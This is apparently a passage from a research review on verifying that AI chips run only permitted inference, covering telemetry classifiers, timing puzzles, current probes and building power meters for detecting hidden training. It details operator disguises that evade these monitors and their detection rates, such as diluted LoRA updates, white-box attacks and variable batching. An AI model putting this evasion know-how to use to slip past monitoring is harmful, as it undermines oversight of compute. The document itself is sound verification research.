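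The network between servers is therefore the better place to look. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking AI chips when the parties have little trust in each other, makes network taps the default way to capture evidence. Taps can count bytes without relying on the chips' own software, but the verifier has to be sure that they cover every cable.

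### New weights on chips that only generate

None of the traces described so far appears on chips that only generate rollouts. The remaining trace on those chips is the weight refresh, which transfers 64 gigabytes to every copy of the example model.

Refreshes vary widely in speed and frequency. The refresh that Wu and colleagues timed inside Meta's data centre ran at about 350 gigabytes a second in total, assuming two bytes per weight. Jaghouar and colleagues achieved about 74 megabytes a second over the internet. With one refresh per step, the run by Senghaas and colleagues would have about 58 refreshes a day, and the fastest test by Wu and colleagues 1,440.

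An inference server also loads weights when it starts, recovers from a crash or switches to another model. These weights usually come from storage, and the software stops serving or restarts around the load. In a refresh, new weights arrive from the training chips and overwrite the old ones while the software keeps running, so the amount of memory in use doesn't change. The software may pause unfinished answers and rebuild their keys and values, which would look like a burst of prefill just after the transfer.

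Timing alone is weak evidence of a refresh. An operator who serves several permitted models on the same chips may swap them many times a day. The operator could also spread a refresh over the whole step. Sending 64 gigabytes in 450 seconds takes only 142 megabytes a second, so there would be no noticeable burst. Readings taken once a second, like those Rahman and Tajdari used, could also miss a short burst. If eight chips share the model, each receives 8 gigabytes, which a modern connection between chip and host can carry in a fraction of a second.

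The content of the loaded weights reliably separates the two cases, because a permitted reload restores the declared model's fingerprint while every refresh produces a new one. A verifier who can read the loaded weights, or force the operator to commit to them, doesn't need to interpret the timing. LoRA makes the transfer hard to notice, because the addition takes only 0.3 gigabytes and many inference services already load such additions for individual customers. The fingerprint check would then have to cover every addition as well as the main weights.

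### Timing puzzles for a chip that nobody trusts

These measurements are worthless if the operator can forge them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to get evidence from a chip even when the operator may have altered both the chip and the computer around it. The verifier sends puzzles to the chip and times the answers. If the chip is doing other work, the answers should come late.

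In one of their four puzzles, the chip must find an input whose hash, a random-looking number computed from the input, falls below a target value. If the chip tries *R* inputs a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average solving time is 1/(*Rp*). A hidden job that takes half of the chip's hashing speed doubles that average. Solving times also vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the average. With *n* solutions, the relative standard error of the measured average is 1/√*n*, so the minimum of about 20 that Monfared and colleagues suggest leaves an error of 22%. To detect a 10% slowdown at two standard errors, the verifier would need 400 solutions.

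Another puzzle is a long chain of squarings, each of which depends on the previous result. Its timings vary much less, and it competes with other work for the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units. A third puzzle multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which occupies the specialised units that AI models rely on. The verifier checks the product *C* = *AB* without repeating the multiplication, by choosing a random vector *r* and testing whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. Five such tests leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong product.

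The last puzzle tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a result that depends on reading it. When the data had moved to the host computer's memory, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much space that it pushed part of the data out, and the verifier could detect this from the delay.

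The competing jobs in these experiments were all language models running inference. Larger models slowed the puzzles more on both the H100 and the T4, a small older chip. So the puzzles can show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but the experiments do not test whether the puzzles can distinguish training from inference. They may not be able to, because decode and prefill compete for the same resources as an optimizer step, which should slow a puzzle that needs memory bandwidth, and a backward pass, which should slow the matrix puzzle. Monfared and colleagues did not set alarm thresholds or measure detection or false-alarm rates.

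They measured power use and model speed over ten minutes while running the tests alongside language models. The three computing puzzles ran continuously and increased power use, and the hash and squaring puzzles noticeably slowed the models. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on power or speed. But it reserves 60 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 64 gigabytes of weights in the running example would no longer fit.

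A gentler version is for the verifier to fill only the memory that declared inference leaves free, leaving no room for training state. This would constrain an operator who trains all the weights on a few chips. It would do much less against a run spread over hundreds of chips or against LoRA, whose extra training state takes less than 3 gigabytes in total. An inference server also uses the free memory to store keys and values for its customers' requests, so filling it would slow the permitted service.

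### Detailed performance counters

A verifier can get far more detail from the chip if it can trust the measuring software. Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, reports how many operations each small program on the chip performed and how many bytes it loaded. *Wave*, sept-usc's published code for a 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, uses such counts to check claims about a model's size during inference. For example, a customer might want to check that a cloud company is running a model at least as large as the one it charges for.

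The number of operations in a matrix multiplication and the bytes it loads depend on the sizes of the matrices, so these counts limit which models could have produced them. Wave searches for a model that fits the counts but contradicts the claim. Its tests set the claimed size 25% below or above the true size, for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three kinds of Nvidia chip. Other tests imitate an operator who splits large layers into smaller multiplications to make a model look smaller than the permitted maximum.

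This could help a verifier catch an undeclared model of a different size. It would not catch a declared model that the operator has trained further, because training changes the values of the weights but not the sizes of the matrices. Counts this detailed should show the backward pass, which adds multiplications that inference never performs, but Wave's tests cover only inference.

Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters, but added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A minute of work would take 13 to 54 minutes, which rules out continuous use on a commercial service. If the verifier profiled only a random thousandth of the work, the average slowdown would be about 1% to 5%. But an operator could easily notice when the profiler was running and delay the weight updates until it stopped.

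### How strong each trace is

The table rates each trace for the 32-billion-parameter example, assuming the readings are genuine and the operator has not tried to disguise the work. The ratings are judgements based on the calculations above. "Generation only" means chips that produce rollouts for updates computed elsewhere.

| Trace | Where to measure it | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Generation only |
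|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and optimizer state | Memory of all chips in the run | Strong in total (448 GB), often weak on one chip | Very weak (under 3 GB) | None |
| Stored activations | Chip memory over time | Moderate, weak if the forward pass is repeated | Similar to full fine-tuning | None |
| Backward-pass arithmetic | Power or chip counters, with a count of tokens | Moderate | Weaker (about half the operations) | None |
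| Optimizer step | Fast power probe or memory-traffic counters | Clear but brief and possibly rare | Weak | None |
| Gradient exchange | Network taps between servers | Strong if the run spans servers | Weak, and absent within one server | None |
| Weight refresh | Network taps, host connection or fingerprints of loaded weights | Weak if the same chips also generate | Very weak if the same chips also generate | Strong for full weights, weak for a LoRA addition |

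## Classifiers that read the chip's own counters

Every recent Nvidia chip reports its power, memory use and several other readings as it runs. These readings are much coarser than a profiler's, but collecting them doesn't slow the chip. They contain nothing about the content of the work, so a state could share them without revealing its weights or data. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published one that uses these readings to detect training, and then spent five rounds trying to defeat it.

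### Nine counters, read once a second

The readings come from NVML, Nvidia's management library. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them every second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the arithmetic units and the memory, and the data going to and from the host computer. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, three for consumers and six for data centres, totalling about 117 chip-hours.

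The chips trained a model in 867 of the runs, and the training was disguised in some way in 421 of these. The undisguised training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters spread over several chips. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 were neither, and included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

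The software cuts each recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and turns each window into 166 numbers. Most are simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of each counter. Others describe patterns over time. Autocorrelation, for example, measures how closely the readings *x* follow the readings from *k* seconds earlier:

*ρ*ₖ = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* is the mean over the window. If a training loop makes power rise and fall every ten seconds, *ρ*₁₀ will be high.

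A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The trees each learn from a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their results into a probability that the window contains training.

One reading a second is too slow to show an optimizer step directly, because the step takes about 33 milliseconds in the running example. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power figure from an H100 or H200 is an average over one second. Even if power halved during the optimizer step, that average would fall by less than 2%. The classifier therefore has to rely on slower patterns, such as the rhythm of the training loop or the growth of memory use at the start of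 a run.

### Accuracy and false alarms

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows as training or not training, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline without evasion, but the test used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all of the disguised ones. The test windows came from runs excluded from the training data, but that data could have included other runs with the same disguise.

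A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. In the study, 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct, partly because 62% of the runs were training. If only one window in 100 contained training, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The state with 10,000 chips would produce 28.8 million half-minute windows a day. Even if none contained training, the verifier would get about 880,000 alarms a day. The verifier could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before raising one, but would then miss more disguised training.

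The rate might be quite different for the service in the example. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference that serves many users at once, which is what a state would run to serve hospitals and ministries. Such a service mixes prefill and decode in proportions that change with demand, and the study doesn't show how often the classifier would mistake it for training.

The classifier seems to work on chip models it wasn't trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models. For the ninth, the B200, their table gives 99.8% and their text 99.4%. Training on a single chip model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre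 chip. A verifier should therefore collect examples from several models. The classifier could also have seen the same workload on the other eight models, which may partly explain the near-perfect results, so a new workload on a new chip would be a harder test.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a separate study on a single chip, supports the basic finding. Its verifier learned only what training looks like for Llama models. It placed the training of Qwen models, which it had not seen, close to that pattern and inference further away. None of the workloads in that comparison were disguised.

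### Five rounds of evasion

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on examples of them. The first round changed how busy the chip appeared to be. The second reduced memory use and imitated other kinds of work, and one of its strategies completely evaded a classifier trained only on undisguised runs. In the third round, they hid weight updates among inference, then countered this by adding cumulative energy and the relation between power and memory to the classifier's inputs. The fourth round combined disguises and spread training over several chips. In the fifth, the evader could examine the inner workings of the fourth-round classifier (a white-box attack).

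In every round, the retrained classifier detected every disguise it had learned. This is weak evidence of how it would perform against a real operator, who will not send the verifier examples of a new disguise. Kimpson (2026) points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that such a classifier is fitted only to the evasions the verifier anticipated. Rahman and Tajdari's test on unseen strategies is therefore more useful. They left one strategy out of the training data and measured how often the classifier still detected it.

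The table groups the paper's 20 strategies by type. The last column describes only the kind of overhead to expect, because the paper does not report how much each strategy slowed training.

| Type of evasion | Strategies | Detection before learning any evasion | Detection as an unseen strategy | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% | Slower training |
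| Reducing memory use | 1 | 18% | 98% | Slower training |
| Imitating or mixing in non-AI work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% | Chip time for the other work |
| Hiding updates among inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% | Chip time for inference, unless customers want it |
| Combining disguises or adding idle time | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% | Up to 95% of chip time idle |
| Disguising training across several chips | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% | Slower training |
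| White-box, full fine-tuning | 1 | Not reported | 87% | Chip time for inference |
| White-box, LoRA | 1 | Not reported | 43% | Chip time for inference, and few trainable parameters |

The classifier's mean accuracy on unseen strategies was 95.2% for the 18 strategies that did not use its internals, and 92.2% for all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp misreport the second figure as 98.2%, which is the accuracy over all runs.

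These means give every strategy equal weight, but an operator can choose the one that works best, so the lowest detection rates matter most. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 strategies. The 59% rate is perhaps the least reliable of these. According to the paper's appendix, the classifier in each test had learned only from strategies of the same round or earlier ones, so for this first-round strategy it had two others to learn from. The main text instead describes training on all the other strategies. If the appendix is right, a classifier trained on examples from all five rounds might do better on that strategy.

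The 43% detection rate for white-box LoRA came from a classifier that had already been trained on every earlier disguise and on white-box full fine-tuning. That rate could still be enough to catch a long run. A chip that ran this disguise all day would produce 2,880 half-minute windows, and the classifier would flag about 1,230 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it would flag about 88 on a chip that did only permitted work, so a verifier who counted alarms over a day would easily notice the difference. But the 43% is an average over three variants of the attack. If the classifier nearly always caught one variant and nearly always missed another, the operator would use the one it missed, and counting would not help. A permitted service that resembled training could also cause alarms all day.

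The multi-chip results are the most encouraging. On servers with up to eight data-centre chips, the classifier detected each of the four strategies at least 99.6% of the time when it had not seen them before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between chips over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection inside a server. None of the nine counters measures NVLink, so the classifier can only have picked up this traffic through its effects on other readings, such as power and utilisation. The four strategies also date from the fourth round, before the evader could examine the classifier. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, whereas an operator who writes custom programs for the chip would have finer control over its behaviour.

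### A classifier that both states can inspect

Rahman and Tajdari describe the white-box attack as a disaster for the verifier, as if a developer had infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the operator would get a copy under the terms of the agreement, because two states that distrust each other would both want to inspect a detector before accepting its verdicts.

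If that is right, even the 43% is too optimistic. The evader in the fifth round had studied the fourth-round classifier, but the unseen-strategy test used a newer one that had also been trained on another white-box attack. The fifth-round attacks on the fourth-round classifier better represent an operator with a copy of the current classifier. Detection in those attacks ranged from 6% to 100%. Such an operator could test disguises in private until one worked, while the verifier could repair the classifier only after learning that it had missed something, and would then have to share the new version too.

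The reply on LessWrong suggests publishing the method but keeping the schedule of measurements secret. This would help against an operator who trains only between measurements, but less against a disguise that works in every measurement window. Rahman and Tajdari argue that evasion wastes so much computing power that it makes no economic sense for the largest training runs. This is clearly true of evasion by idling, because a chip that is idle 95% of the time needs 20 times as long to do the same training. Mixing training with real customer requests wastes much less computing power. The reply also points out that an operator who isn't motivated by money may be willing to pay and wait.

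### Reinforcement learning in these tests

None of the 867 training runs was reinforcement learning. The paper sorts them all into supervised training, two ways of distributing training over several chips, LoRA fine-tuning and disguised runs, and its appendix of evasion strategies includes no reinforcement learning. The classifier has therefore never been tested on separating rollouts from other inference, or on recognising updates computed from rollouts.

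Two of the third-round strategies come closest. One made online learning, in which a model keeps learning as new data arrive, look like inference. The classifier detected it 57% of the time before training on any evasion strategies, and 100% of the time after training on other strategies but not this one. The second strategy diluted weight updates with 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much inference. Detection started at 52% to 60% and rose to an average of 87% after the classifier trained on other strategies. That average covers all four levels of dilution, so the heaviest may have escaped detection more often than the others.

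The updates' share of the chip's time is also unclear. If the ratios count batches of equal size, and training on a batch takes three times as much arithmetic as inference on it, updates made up 60% of the arithmetic at the lightest dilution and 13% at the heaviest. An operator who used only a tenth of the rollouts in the running example would need 4% of chip time for updates, well below any share in the test.

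Undisguised reinforcement learning may be easier to detect than these diluted runs, at least on the chips that compute the updates. In the running example, chips that do both jobs generate for 328 seconds and then train for 123. Most 30-second windows would fall entirely within one phase, and a window full of training should look much like the ordinary training the classifier already recognises. If separate pools of chips did the two jobs, the training chips would produce such windows nearly all the time. The generating chips would produce none, and a classifier would be correct to label them as inference.

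This argument assumes that training on rollouts produces the same slow patterns as training on existing text, which seems plausible but needs testing. The argument also fails if the operator splits the training phase into short pieces and mixes them with customer requests. The workload would then resemble the diluted strategy or, if the operator also used LoRA and had a copy of the classifier, the strategy detected 43% of the time. A useful next step would be to record a full reinforcement learning run in each chip layout, alongside a busy permitted service, and measure both error rates.

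### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to defeat other features. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. They argue that an operator can move the extra energy use around or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it.

The argument compares equal numbers of tokens, but none of the nine counters measures how many tokens the chip processed. In an hour, an H100 working on the 32-billion-parameter model at 40% of its peak speed could process 22.5 million tokens in prefill or do the arithmetic for training on 7.5 million. The two tasks may use very similar amounts of energy, in which case energy use would not distinguish them.

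In another experiment in the same study, Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 configurations of non-training work on one model of H100, and 101 of them had an arithmetic intensity within the range of training. In some configurations, language-model prefill matched training almost exactly. They concluded that a detector needs to use patterns over time. The two-stage classifier they propose for actual use first separates AI from other work, then separates training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, partly so that an operator can't fool it by imitating those levels. This design is sensible, but it means the decision between training and inference isn't based on the energy argument.

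Decode causes a bigger problem, because generating a token can take more energy than training on one. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured a model with about one billion parameters on an H200, answering 16 requests at once with about 4,000 tokens of context each. They describe the energy of a batch as

*E*(*n*) = *E*₀ + *n* *E*₁

where *n* is the length of each answer in tokens, *E*₁ is the energy to add one token to all 16 answers, and *E*₀ covers prefill and setup. Answers of 10 tokens took 1,190 joules in total, and answers of 512 tokens took 5,930. So *E*₁ is about 9.4 joules, or 0.59 joules per generated token. That leaves about 1,100 joules for *E*₀, or at most 0.017 joules for each of the roughly 65,000 prompt tokens.

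By this estimate, generating a token took about 35 times as much energy as reading one. If training on a token takes three times as much energy as reading it, generation took about 12 times as much as training would have. The ratio would shrink with larger batches. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) also found that decode used most of the energy in inference, at about 1.7 joules per generated token, and prefill used very little. An operator could therefore lower the energy used per token by replacing some generation with training.

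A verifier could still predict how much energy the declared inference should take and look for an excess. This would require separate counts of prompt and generated tokens, as well as batch sizes and context lengths. In measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues, total energy per generated token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules when answers grew from 10 to 512 tokens, with the same model on the same chip. An error of that size would hide a training run. If updates added 4% to a chip's energy use, the prediction would have to be accurate to within a few percent. And if the token counts came from the operator, the operator could report more tokens than the chips had processed.

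### Forged and replayed readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine, which is reasonable for a cloud tenant but not for a state that owns the chips. The state could send invented numbers, or record the readings from a day of real inference and replay them while the chips trained. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can fix this. Even a perfect classifier would accept the replayed readings, because they do show permitted work.

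Rahman and Tajdari made one comparison with an outside measurement, running 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a smart plug that measured its total power. For undisguised workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the chip reported, so the chip's own figures were quite accurate. Some disguises also kept the computer's main processor busy, and the chip's counters did not record this extra activity at all. With those disguises, wall power exceeded chip power by 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

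To make the counters themselves trustworthy, Rahman and Tajdari require three hardware protections:

- **A tamper-resistant way to read the counters.** The monitoring software has to get the values from a part of the chip that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected area of the firmware. Otherwise the operator could change the numbers before anyone recorded them.
- **An authenticated channel to the verifier.** The chip signs each message with a secret key built into the hardware, so the operator can't substitute readings from another job. Each message also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, which makes an old recording useless.
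- **Secure boot for the monitoring software.** Before the monitor starts, the hardware checks that its code and classifier are the approved versions. This stops the operator from installing a classifier that labels everything as inference.

These protections would not make disguised training easier to recognise, because readings from a well-disguised run are misleading even when signed. They also have to withstand an operator who can open up the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that some such mechanisms could use security features that chips already have, with only a software change. But they list protection against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, as an open problem.

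Nvidia's chips can already prove which firmware they run, but their telemetry does not yet have this protection, according to *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared three designs for measuring computation on the chip and judged that adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest but the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that a full system of on-chip measurement would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips.

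## Power measured outside the operator's control

A verifier who can't trust a chip's own readings can instead measure the electricity that goes into it. The operator can then change the measurement only by changing what the chip does or by physically interfering with the sensor or the power supply. Power also seems to carry enough information to be useful. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* separated training from inference using power readings alone, although those readings came from the chip. Researchers have since studied outside sensors on the cable that feeds a single chip and on the supply to a whole building.

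### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the power cable of an H200 and sampled it about 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. The coil does not respond to changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it shows how the current fluctuates but not how much power the chip draws on average. A verifier therefore cannot use it to measure total energy, but can see fast fluctuations that once-a-second readings average away.

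The study has 930 recordings of undisguised work. For each of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference and three kinds of training ten times each. The three kinds were full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip adds up gradients from several small batches before each optimizer step. The other 250 recordings cover 25 workloads outside AI, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

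Their software turns each recording into 30 numbers. Twenty-two describe how the fluctuations divide between fast and slow, and eight describe patterns over time, such as how often the signal repeats. A random forest first separates AI from other work and then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, while a classifier that always output "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

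The probe doesn't need to be so fast. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%. For the state with 10,000 chips, at two bytes per reading, that reduction would cut the data from about 195 gigabytes per second to less than one. Installing the probes may be harder than storing the data. The chip in the study was a card with its own power cable, but the H200s in many large AI servers plug directly into a circuit board and have no cable to clamp.

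Training stood out mainly because power dips during the optimizer step, when the chip is mostly waiting for memory. The current fluctuates strongly during the forward and backward passes, probably because the chip keeps starting and finishing large matrix multiplications. During the dip, the fluctuations are much weaker and mostly slow. An idle chip's current also fluctuates weakly, but the fluctuations are mostly high-frequency noise.

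### Four disguises and a rule for dips

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, ten for each combination of model and disguise. One disguise cut the optimizer step into small pieces and ran inference between them. Another throttled the training. A third mixed ordinary training steps with decoy inference, and a fourth mixed LoRA training steps with decoy inference.

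The table gives the share of recordings that the classifier labelled as training. Each range is a 95% confidence interval for the average over the 17 models.

| Workload | Learned from undisguised runs only | Also learned the other three disguises | Learned all four disguises, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimizer step in pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% |
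| Throttled training | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Diluted training | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with the dip rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The middle column matters most if an operator invents a new disguise. There, the classifier missed a large share of the diluted LoRA runs but almost none of the others. It did much better after training on this disguise, even on new models, so an unfamiliar disguise seems to be a bigger problem than an unfamiliar model. None of the tests combined the two.

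Diluted LoRA is hard to detect because the update fills only about 1% of the recording, or 50 milliseconds. The classifier's 30 numbers describe the full five seconds, and such a short event hardly changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for a single dip. The software measures the size of the fluctuations, *e*, in steps of half a millisecond and computes

depth = 1 − min(*e*₂₀) / median(*e*)

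where *e*₂₀ is the average of *e* over 20 milliseconds. A steady signal has a depth near zero, and a complete silence lasting 20 milliseconds has a depth of 1. Diluted LoRA recordings typically reached 0.68. If the classifier says "inference" but the depth is above a threshold, 0.32 for the classifier in the middle column, the rule changes the label to "training". It does this only if more than half of the signal's power during the dip lies below 10,000 cycles a second, which excludes idle moments.

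The rule raised detection to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it with diluted LoRA in mind, so this figure no longer measures performance against a disguise that the verifier hasn't anticipated. They also chose the lowest threshold at which the rule relabelled none of the 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work, so it could not add a false alarm on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule increased the false-alarm rate by about 0.6 percentage points for the classifier trained only on undisguised runs, and by about 2.5 points for the one trained on three disguises. An increase of 2.5 points would mean about 430 extra alarms a day from each chip that did only permitted work.

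The dip may also depend on the training software. With 100 million LoRA parameters, an H200 should need only about 0.6 milliseconds to move the data for an Adam step. The updates in these recordings lasted far longer, perhaps because the software updated hundreds of small matrices one after another, with a delay before each. An operator could merge these updates into one operation. Even if power fell to zero for 0.6 milliseconds, a 20-millisecond average would drop by just 3%, far too little to trigger the rule. The operator might also run inference on the matrix units while the optimizer step uses the memory, so that no dip appears. None of the four disguises used either method.

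The disguises reduced training throughput, measured in tokens per second, by 28% to 69% compared with undisguised full fine-tuning. A 69% reduction makes training take more than three times as long. Diluted LoRA reduced throughput by 34% to 69% on the four models with reported figures. LoRA normally runs faster than full fine-tuning, so the reduction would be larger compared with undisguised LoRA. The decoy inference counts as waste in these figures, but an operator with real customers could process their requests instead.

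Diluted LoRA was also the hardest case to detect with the chip's own counters, and Rahman and Tajdari caught it 43% of the time. The probe caught it 48% to 88% of the time using only five seconds of data, but the comparison favors the probe because the evader in the counter study knew how the classifier worked. An operator who knows the dip rule could try to evade it, starting with the two changes described above.

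### Decode was missing from the inference examples

In all the inference recordings, the models only read batches of 512-token texts (prefill) and did not generate any text (decode). This suits an experiment on the effects of training, because each model's inference and training recordings then differ only in the backward pass and the optimizer step. But none of the recordings include a chatbot writing a reply or a model generating rollouts, so the classifier's 97% accuracy does not apply to either.

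Decode could cause both false alarms and missed optimizer steps, because memory speed limits decode and the optimizer step alike. Suppose the fluctuations have a size of 100 during prefill, 40 during decode and 30 during an optimizer step (these numbers are invented). A server that spends most of a window on prefill and then decodes for 20 milliseconds produces a dip 0.6 deep, which is well above the threshold and could raise a false alarm. If the server spends most of the window on decode, the median falls to 40 and an optimizer step has a depth of only 0.25, so the rule would miss it. Decode might have a different mix of fast and slow fluctuations that would allow a better rule, and recording it on the same chip would be an obvious next experiment.

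In large reinforcement learning runs, most five-second windows on the chips that compute updates would contain no optimizer step, so the classifier would have to recognise the backward pass without one. It may be able to, since the forward and backward passes also differ at low frequencies, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure this separately.

### The rhythm of a training run in a building's power

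Probing every chip requires physical access to all the servers, and probably inspectors on site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter on the building's supply could detect a large training run. The detector relies on synchronous training, in which all the chips work in step. The chips compute gradients at high power, then draw less power while they exchange them. In a typical large run this cycle repeats about once a second, and because thousands of chips do it together, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

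Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so all the power traces in their detection tests are simulated. For training, they adapted a model that Ko and Zhu built to study the effect of AI on electricity grids. In this model, power rises and falls 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and the high-power phase lasts 55% to 80% of each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves from published descriptions of how inference software schedules its work, and have not checked it against measured power.

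The step frequency of a real run drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for hours. A test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which finds the most likely path of the frequency over time.

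The tracker divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 evenly spaced frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to maximise the score

*V* = (1/*N*) [Σ *L*ⱼ − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

where *N* is the number of frames and *k*ⱼ is the position, from 1 to 23, of the frequency picked in frame *j*. *L*ⱼ is the natural logarithm of the signal's strength at that frequency divided by the median strength in the frame. Moving to a neighbouring frequency costs one point, so following a strong rhythm as it drifts is worthwhile and jumping between random peaks is not. The tracker raises an alarm when *V* is above about 0.91. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73.

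At this threshold the false-alarm rate is 1% per five-minute window, or about three alarms a day for the whole building. The tracker detected every undisguised run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% at the largest drift tested. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 cycles a second. The meter can be fairly simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. When it averaged over one second, the high and low phases largely cancelled out and detection fell to 32%.

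These results apply to a run that uses most of the building's power. In the simulations, one job used 90% of the power available for AI work. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs used about 1.25% each. These also ran when the main job was inference, so the alarm threshold already allows for small training jobs. If the state in the example trained on 256 of its 10,000 chips, the run would use about 2.6% of the power, only about twice as much as one of these background jobs.

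Kimpson and colleagues tested a main run that used as little as 20% of the power, and the tracker always detected it. But the rest of the power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, each with its own rhythm, so the result does not show that the tracker would find such a run among customer requests. To look for runs of a few hundred chips, a verifier would probably need a meter on each rack or row of servers.

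### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24% of windows, at a setting that made training take more than two and a half times as long.

Only one disguise hid more than half of the windows, by varying how much work the chips did before each exchange of gradients. Normally, the chips process a fixed number of small batches, here eight, before each exchange. If the number varies unpredictably, the low-power phases come at irregular times. No chip has to wait, so the number of tokens processed per second stays the same. One version raised the average to 25 small batches, with 64 or more in about one step in ten, and hid 55% of windows. A second version kept the average at eight and hid 73%.

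The operator pays through less efficient learning. According to a standard approximation, an optimizer step on *B* small batches makes a fraction

*B* / (*B* + *B*ₙ)

of the progress that a step with a perfectly measured gradient would make, where *B*ₙ describes how noisy the gradients are. Kimpson and colleagues measured a *B*ₙ of about 14 in their small test model. A step on eight small batches then makes 36% of the possible progress. A step on 64 makes 82%, but needs eight times as much computation, so each small batch contributes only 28% as much as before.

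To measure how much extra compute the disguise requires, researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights on an A100. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more compute to reach the same quality as normal training, and the one that hid 73% needed 93% more. The second version hid more with less extra compute, so 93% is the more relevant figure. Tuning the training settings for the disguise lowered it to 81%. That much extra compute would be a serious burden for a company, but a state might accept it. The figure might also be quite different for a model a thousand times larger.

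Reinforcement learning is harder to hide when the verifier observes for longer. Kimpson and colleagues simulated day-long runs and combined the evidence from all the windows, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. The verifier caught every run that used the higher-overhead disguise within six hours. With the lower-overhead disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day.

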